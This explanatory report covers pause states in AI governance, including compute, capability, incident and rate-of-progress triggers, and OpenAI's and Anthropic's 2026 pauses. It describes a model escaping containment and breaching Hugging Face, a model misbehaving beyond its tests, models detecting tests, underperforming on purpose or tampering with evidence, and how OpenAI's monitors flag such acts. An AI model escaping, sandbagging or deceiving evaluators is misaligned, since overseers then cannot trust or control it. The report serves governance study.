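# Pause states in AI governance: triggers, enforcement and their effect on development timelines

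## What is a pause state, and how does it differ from a ban or a slowdown?

A pause state is a period in which an AI project must stop or cut back specified work until a review permits it to resume. OpenAI imposed one on itself in September 2026 after a research model in training got past the restrictions that kept it off the live internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that work would resume once OpenAI had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the safeguards fail.

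A pause state has five parts. The trigger is the event or measurement that starts the pause. The scope is the set of activities that must stop. The authority is whoever can impose and enforce the pause. The review is the examination carried out during the pause, and the exit condition is what someone must show, or what date must pass, before work restarts.

In OpenAI's case the trigger was an incident. The scope was wide, but according to the company statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the pause applied only to OpenAI's most capable models and stopped inference (running a model to get answers out of it) only where the model could use tools. Authority and review both lay with OpenAI, which decided when to stop, what to test and whether the tests had gone well. The exit condition required both closing a security gap and completing a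 further round of testing. The pause was voluntary because nobody outside the company had to agree to any of this, though its effect on a stopped run was much the same as that of a mandatory pause.

Two people who both favour "a pause" can disagree about all five parts, and also about what it applies to, such as a whole programme or a single model. OpenAI's programme was due to resume, but the company planned to train a new model instead of resuming the one that caused the trouble, so the pause was permanent for that model.

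### The stages at which a project can stop

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the longest-established stage, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples. The computation this takes is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days of continuous running. This measure is useful for designing pauses because a rule can specify a number of FLOP in advance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regarded total training computation as a good proxy for a system's power, so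 a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. Halting a project before or during pretraining prevents the model from being created, but the decision to halt must be made before anyone can test what the finished model would be able to do.

The next stage is post-training, which refines the pretrained model, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Many of the tasks involve writing and running code or using other software tools, so an unfinished model is already acting on real computers and can do damage outside the training run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while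 smaller training runs continued. A pause can therefore apply to a single stage of development, and to runs of a particular size within that stage.

Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. A pause that covered only pretraining would therefore miss a growing share of those improvements. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that rule, a run would be paused by default until the developer produced the documentation, whereas a run usually continues unless something triggers a pause.

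Internal use begins when a company's own staff start using the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment, and it had a practical reason to do so. Earlier in 2026, it had given some staff monitored access to a model built to work for long stretches on open-ended problems, then withdrew the access when the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) described how the company studied the failures and added evaluations based on them before letting some staff back in. A pause on training or release would not have addressed the problem, because training was over and the model had not been released.

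The last stage is release, when customers or the public get the model. A pause at this stage is a release hold, which delays outside access while training and internal use may continue. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A release hold and a training pause guard against different risks. A release hold keeps a dangerous model from people who would misuse it. It does not protect against a model that misbehaves inside the laboratory, and the developer can still use the withheld model for its own research. A training pause stops developers from building the next model but leaves existing models on sale, so customers may not notice the pause.

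That research use has become the more serious gap because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right about the cause, a release hold could cost a company a good deal of revenue but slow the growth of capabilities very little, because the company would still be using the withheld model to develop its replacement.

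### Pacing, bans and shutdowns

Pacing means limiting the rate at which capabilities advance without stopping development. Under Amodei's proposal, training and technical progress continue, but companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as their developers intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. No project has to seek release from a general stop. In practice, the distinction between pacing and a pause is less clear, because a company presumably has to wait until an evaluator confirms that its safeguards are adequate. A pacing rule applied strictly would therefore produce a series of short pauses.

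The term "pacing" is also used loosely. OpenAI used it in the title of a statement announcing a halt to some of its training. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) accordingly counts a temporary pause as a form of pacing, whereas Amodei distinguishes the two. Amodei's narrower sense is more useful because developers and regulators need to know whether work has to stop.

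A ceiling on training computation is a form of pacing rather than a pause, because it removes only one source of progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a ceiling would not halt AI development even if it were set below the amounts that developers commonly use, because better training data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. Training runs under the ceiling stay legal, and each can produce a stronger model than the last.

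A pause differs from a permanent ban in including some account of how it ends. Finke cites Aguirre (2023) as an example of the permanent position, that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability. Some prohibitions fall in between because their exit conditions are so demanding or so vague that nobody can say when they would be met. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, another open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The one-sentence statement names no body to decide whether the consensus exists or how much support is enough. Without a reviewer, the two conditions cannot bring the prohibition to an end, so it is fairer to call it an open-ended ban than a pause.

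Even a treaty with no exit clause would not be strictly permanent, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as Finke explains, lets the parties end an agreement at any time if all of them consent. A single party generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal, the nature of the treaty implies it, or circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke's most likely example of such a change is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Leaving out an exit clause therefore in practice gives every signatory a veto over lifting the restriction, which governments that worry about being trapped will weigh before they sign.

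A shutdown withdraws a deployed model that people are already using. A developer can shut down a model without pausing development, or pause development while leaving every product running. Engineers also use "shutdown" to mean an emergency stop to a single training run, which is over as soon as the run ends. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a run in this way, then decided to pause its other work on its most capable models. The stop dealt with one misbehaving model, but other runs might have had the same weakness, so the pause had to last until somebody had checked.

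### A mandated pause, worked through

Company pauses tend to be improvised. The August 2026 proposal from Lifland and colleagues is a useful example of a pause that a government would impose by design, partly because it sets out what would replace the pause when it ended. They call their ideas tentative and say they spent most of a week on them.

Their plan begins with an order from the US government that companies temporarily stop improving the capabilities of frontier models, including models they use only internally. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use all of their computing power for inference for outside customers. Chips running inference can't be used for training at the same time, and an inspector can check how a company allocates its chips without judging which experiments are dangerous. The rule is also much stricter than a cap on the size of training runs. Researchers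 could still think up better algorithms, but they would have no computing power to test them.

Lifland and colleagues regard this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. They propose two options for those rules and advise choosing one. The first sets minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for everything else, including training stronger models. Outside auditors with extensive access would check the shares. Because safety research is hard to tell from capabilities research, the auditors would make sure that the company published nearly all the code and results from the safety share, rather than try to judge which work belonged there. A company that slipped capabilities work into that share would then be giving the work to its competitors. The government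 would meanwhile measure how fast capabilities were rising and adjust the shares.

The alternative candidate would let companies automate their own research only with models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This targets recursive self-improvement by delaying when each model can help to build the next. In the longer run, the group would prefer to regulate risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the law would set a ceiling on that estimate. The group's illustrative ceiling is a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per company per month. A company at that limit for a year would run a cumulative risk of about 11 per cent, so the ceiling is less cautious than it sounds. The group warns that risk assessment is subjective and that the scheme would work poorly under an incompetent or malicious government.

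Of the five parts, the plan handles scope and authority well and the trigger less well. The group suggests skipping the pause if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away, so somebody would have to decide how far is enough. The exit condition also differs from that of OpenAI's pause in September, which was to end when the company had satisfied itself about a technical question. This pause would end when the government had its next set of rules ready, regardless of what anyone had learned about the models' safety. If the rule-writing stalled, the pause could continue indefinitely. If it went quickly, training would resume with models no safer than before, and safety would depend entirely on the new rules.

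### From an open letter to actual pauses

The idea of pausing frontier AI reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

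The proposed pause was incomplete as a design. It had no trigger beyond the date of the letter. Its scope depended on the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute admitted that this was undefined and suggested using computation as a stand-in. The exit condition was a minimum period of six months, and the signatories did not say what should happen if the protocols were not ready by then. This was a real possibility, because the institute itself expected the accompanying government measures to take longer than six months.

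The laboratories did not stop. Amodei, whose company would have had to, argued in 2026 that a pause had made little sense at the time because nobody could say how to use the extra months. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and studying them for those dangers was, he said, like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are worth studying in this way, and that an extra year or two would now be useful. His point about alignment research is a good one, but the signatories also wanted regulators, audits, liability rules and a way to track large concentrations of computing power, none of which had to wait for more capable models.

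Researchers soon proposed their own designs, including Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which Finke lists among several proposals to limit frontier AI. Companies made their first collective promise in May 2024, when sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no safeguard could bring the risk back under the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the pledges in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* as commitments to halt models.

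Each company that promised to pause would set its own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties, and would judge for itself whether the remaining risk was low enough to continue. How far the promise amounted to a pause therefore depended on what the company then wrote down. The AI developer Magic has both a specific clause and a vague one in the same document. If its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has tests for dangerous capabilities, it will halt further development until the tests are ready, so outsiders can tell when the pause should start and end. Elsewhere it promises to delay or pause development "in the worst case", until it has mitigated or contained a dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults that second clause for not setting an explicit threshold for the pause or explaining what would count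 as sufficient mitigation.

In 2026, actual pauses followed the earlier requests and promises. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work, and in June a government imposed a halt through an export-control order.

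## What should set off a pause, and how reliable are the triggers?

OpenAI's pause of August 2026 had two separate triggers. The first was an incident in which one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The second was a capability threshold, a line set at a stated dangerous ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. The other kinds of trigger are the amount of training computation, the measured rate of progress, and the calendar, which imposes a wait whether or not anyone has found a danger. The earlier a trigger acts, the less anyone knows about the model, and much of the disagreement about triggers is over how to balance acting early against knowing more.

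### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold sets off a pause when a training run passes a stated number of FLOP, or when a cluster of chips exceeds a stated speed. The developer can calculate a run's FLOP before training starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) prefers this trigger to the others. It gives 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster as typical figures in regulatory proposals. A cluster running at that speed would reach the run threshold in about 28 hours. The paper also considers memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, which affect what a cluster can train, but judges them too complicated to use except as secondary checks.

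The main argument for a compute threshold is that people can only test a model for dangers they have already imagined. A threshold also covers models with unforeseen abilities, and it applies before those abilities exist. But compute is a rough guide to danger, so a threshold can stop work on a large, harmless model while allowing work on a small one trained for a harmful specialty to continue.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today will require about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would therefore catch that capability today but miss it once algorithms improve.

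A factor of 3 may well be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. If it falls tenfold, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after one year and 10²⁴ after two. At the chip speed assumed earlier, ten thousand chips need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, a hundred of those chips could produce the same capability in the same time, and they would be much harder for an inspector to spot.

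Nobody knows the factor well. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. The earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a range of about 2 to 22 months for the required computation to halve, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The factor probably also varies with model size. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 in which the gains grew as models used more computation. If that still holds, the threshold goes out of date fastest for the largest training runs, which are the ones it is meant to catch.

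Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the line, lowering it when a model matches the previous best performance with less computation. This is sensible, but the correction always comes after somebody has trained the more efficient model, so the frequency of the reviews matters a good deal. If the computation needed for a given performance falls tenfold each year, a line reset annually is ten times too high just before each review, while one reset quarterly is 1.8 times too high.

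Another remedy is to measure what training produces instead of what goes into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Better algorithms lower perplexity just as extra computation does, so a perplexity threshold would also catch models that improved through efficiency gains. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores as a first step. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined them for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The scores cover 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

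Perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in between came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A perplexity trigger would have missed that progress. Scores also depend on how each company divides text into units and on its training data, so regulators could not yet apply one threshold to several companies. Mowshowitz still wants every frontier developer to publish its scores, because the trend across one company's models is informative even if scores can't be compared between companies.

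### Capability thresholds in the companies' own rules

A capability threshold is based directly on the dangerous things a model can do. The developer tests the model on dangerous or closely related tasks, consults experts, and decides whether the results cross a line it set in advance. In the company frameworks, the firm that built the model both runs the main tests and interprets the results.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. If a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards that minimise the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A Critical finding can therefore stop training until those safeguards are in place.

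Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model, given suitable tools, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

Anthropic's first pause rule was firmer than its current one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss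 new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also downgraded one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help, to a checkpoint that prompted further testing, because it had decided that the ability did not call for stronger safeguards at the level it had first described.

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still barred the company from deploying or even storing a model unless the model was well short of the thresholds or already had the required safeguards.

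In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

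The current policy has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- **New weapons:** the model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** people rely heavily on the model and give it sensitive access, and it has enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences.
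- **Automated research:** the model can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research.

None of these thresholds stops training by itself. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. The promise does not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is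 probably the most likely case and the one in which people would most want a commitment. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might pause in other circumstances, and the policy now commits it to "strongly consider" doing so, but an outsider can't tell when that would happen.

| Level | What the company must do | Does it stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Reduce the risk before release | No |
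| OpenAI: Critical | Reduce the risk before release and during development | Yes, while safeguards are missing |
| Anthropic: known and new weapons | Maintain or extend its existing protections | No |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI | Publish its assessment of the model's abilities, tendencies and risk | No |
| Anthropic: automated research | Strengthen security, log and monitor AI development, publish reports for outside review | Only in the two situations above |

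OpenAI has also loosened its commitments with competitors in mind. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". After revising its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models became more capable, and presented the revision as strengthening the requirements for them. Both descriptions can be right, since the new rules allowed the release of riskier models but required stronger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting the framework again, because most of it dated from 2023 and its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

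Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, ties safeguards to "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for its safety before an external launch, so the main effect is a hold on release. For the levels that concern AI research, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

### How often would a test be wrong?

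Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its tests. In a review of the first year, included in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it reported that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. The results might therefore have understated what the models could do. Other tests could not show whether models were a safe distance below the threshold, because the science did not allow confident predictions. By February 2026, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the AI research threshold, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted.

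More capable models are also harder to test, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. Anthropic now declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard for misaligned AI, partly because AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It also wants outside reviewers who understand how a model can mislead its evaluators. It advises analysts to consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence once those systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Anthropic knows its models closely, but its warnings don't establish how often such deception happens. Tests can also fail without deception. The OpenAI model built for long-running work passed its earlier tests, then misbehaved in ways they had not covered.

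Even a fairly good test would produce many unnecessary pauses, because dangerous models are presumably rare. Suppose reviewers test 40 models, of which 2 are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. On average, it flags 1.6 dangerous models (80 per cent of 2) and 3.8 safe ones (10 per cent of 38). Only 1.6 of the 5.4 pauses, or about 30 per cent, are warranted, and 0.4 dangerous models get through.

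The reviewers can move the line. The figures below for the lenient and strict lines are also invented, but they show the usual pattern, in which a stricter line catches more dangerous models and causes more false alarms.

| Line | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Pauses warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 60%, wrongly flags 2% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 61% |
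| Middle: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Strict: catches 95%, wrongly flags 25% | 1.9 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 17% |

The best line depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do compared with a pause. Moving from the lenient line to the middle one adds about 3.4 pauses and stops 0.4 more dangerous models. If a pause reliably prevents the harm, this is worthwhile when a dangerous model would do more than about 9 times as much damage as a pause. Moving on to the strict line adds 6 pauses and stops 0.3 more dangerous models, so the ratio has to exceed 20. Two people who agree completely about the test's accuracy might therefore choose different lines. Someone who fears a catastrophe will choose the strict line and accept that five pauses in six are unnecessary, while someone who expects nothing worse than a product recall will choose the lenient one.

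The same test becomes more useful as dangerous models become more common. If 10 of the 40 were dangerous, about 73 per cent of the pauses would be warranted. If deliberate underperformance halved the detection rate to 40 per cent in the original example, only 17 per cent of pauses would be warranted and, on average, 1.2 of the 2 dangerous models would get through. Repeating the test would not help much, because a model that recognised it the first time would probably do so again.

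Adding a second, different test is more promising. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, retesting the flagged models would flag 1.28 dangerous models and 0.38 safe ones again, so 77 per cent of the longer pauses would be warranted. However, 0.72 dangerous models would pass one of the two tests and avoid the longer pause. This suggests making the first pause short and easy to trigger, and reserving the long pause for models that also fail a closer examination.

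### Incidents

An incident trigger doesn't depend on a forecast, because it responds to something that has already gone wrong, such as a model escaping its test environment or breaking into another company's systems. This leaves much less room to argue about whether the danger is real, which may be why incidents produced some of the clearest pauses of 2026.

OpenAI built a version of this trigger into its daily work. In August 2026, it described a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless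 they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A sensitive trigger makes sense here because the pause is small and causes little disruption. The monitoring itself is more demanding, using about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it watches.

An incident can't trigger a pause if nobody detects it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered some other work involving tools. An incident rule can also discourage monitoring, because a company that monitors more closely will find more reasons to stop. Any such rule therefore needs a separate duty to monitor.

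A pause triggered by an incident also comes late. A stolen file or a hacked server leaves time to learn from the mistake, but the first incident with a far more capable model might not. Someone also has to decide which incidents are serious enough to trigger a pause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a procedure for detecting, investigating and reporting "critical safety incidents", but the company itself first decides which incidents qualify.

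### The rate of progress

Some of the most serious worries are about the speed of AI progress more than any single ability. If recursive self-improvement speeds up, dangerous abilities of every kind could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's automated research threshold includes a trigger based on speed. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, or if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

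The second test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the previous rate, meaning two years' worth of progress in one. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

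Doubling researchers' output would not be enough, because it might not double progress. Most of the available figures, however, measure output. METR (2026) noted self-reported productivity gains of about 4 times and about 2 times in two earlier reports, both of which urged caution in interpreting them. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in the code its staff added, but it is hard to convert that figure into a gain in research.

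In late 2026, METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using a combined index of benchmark scores, they estimated that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

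The early-warning threshold is a speed-up by a factor of 2. The best available measurement is just below that, with a margin of error that extends well to either side, so people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the company had passed 2 overall, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further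 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

One difficulty is that progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. A trigger based only on the speed of progress would have gone off. Whether that would have been a false alarm depends on whether the pause is meant to address fast progress in general or runaway self-improvement in particular.

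Anthropic has chosen the narrower purpose. In July 2026, it clarified that the threshold would not apply if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The company argues that other forces might keep offsetting AI's contribution, so the trend might continue. That is reasonable while those forces last, but if they ended suddenly, the acceleration would appear with little warning.

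A rate is also slow to measure, since it takes months of new models to establish a trend. Cotra's simple extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls it naive, but if it were even roughly right, a trigger that needed a year of data would go off too late. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. A safer design would put the line lower, perhaps at 1.5 times the old rate, and attach milder consequences to it. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

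### Waiting periods

A waiting period requires almost no measurement. Lifland and colleagues, for example, suggest a nine-month lag for models used to automate AI research. Nobody would have to find a model dangerous, and an auditor would need only the date its training ended and a record of how the company uses it. They expect the delay to lengthen the period over which AI becomes much more capable, and to postpone the point at which models could sabotage AI research and align their successors to themselves.

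The false-alarm example helps explain when such a blunt rule makes sense. With the middle line, reviewers pass 34.6 models on average, of which 0.4 are dangerous, or about one in 86. If a dangerous model would do more than 86 times as much harm as a pause, it is worth pausing even the models that pass, so the test result makes no difference to the decision. Plausible estimates of the harm from a catastrophe are far above that ratio. But the calculation assumes that the pause prevents the harm. For that to happen, somebody has to use those months to look for problems and be able to extend the pause if they find any.

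A fixed wait also becomes stricter as progress speeds up, even if nobody revises it. If models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, a nine-month wait holds back as much progress as a 17-month wait would have at the old rate.

A waiting period that begins when training ends is hard to apply because companies keep adjusting their models for months, so the end date is unclear. If every update restarts the wait, developers have a reason to leave known flaws unfixed. But if updates never restart it, a company can begin the wait with a half-finished model and do the important training afterwards. A workable rule would probably allow small corrections and restart the wait for any update that noticeably raised the model's abilities, but this would require some of the testing that the wait was meant to avoid.

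### Who should have to prove what?

The results that matter most for a pause are often unclear. In early August 2026, OpenAI had a few days of test results and some expert assessments of its model Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities, and it tightened its safeguards on that basis. It did not conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold until September. If the rule had required proof of danger first, the model would have spent more than three weeks under the weaker safeguards.

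METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic shows how much depends on a trigger's wording. The central estimate was 1.9, and the interval reached down to 1.5. A rule that required either a central estimate above 2 or confidence that the speed-up exceeded 2 would not have triggered a pause. A rule that applied unless the company could rule out a doubling would easily have triggered one.

Developers have increasingly accepted, at least in principle, that they should justify continuing. The usual form is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about applying them to frontier AI as still young. OpenAI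 wants its training documentation to reach the standard of a safety case eventually, but concedes that unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation and nuclear power.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* extended the idea to the whole field, proposing that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, but the objection is fair until someone outside the company decides which safeguards are sufficient. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for continuing relies heavily on what competitors are doing,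 the board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve.

The main objection to putting the burden of proof on developers is that nobody can prove a model harmless, so a hostile reviewer could keep asking for more evidence forever. A safety case partly solves this problem, because a company can meet a standard of "safe enough in a particular setting", provided the regulator states it in advance. The burden can also vary with the stakes. A developer might need only a brief explanation to restart a small experiment after an alert, but a full safety case to continue its largest training run.

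Putting the burden of proof on the regulator would be harder to defend, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. A regulator that had to prove danger from the public version would seldom succeed, even when the danger was real.

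## What happened when AI companies paused their own work?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier training twice and withdrew a flagship model shortly before its planned release, and Anthropic put off training its next model. In every case, the company imposed the pause on itself, carried out the review and decided when the pause was over. The pauses differed much more in their triggers, scopes and exit conditions.

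| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | A security incident and early signs of Critical cyber ability | Reinforcement learning on the newest models for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Better isolation and monitoring, plus evidence from smaller runs before the largest one |
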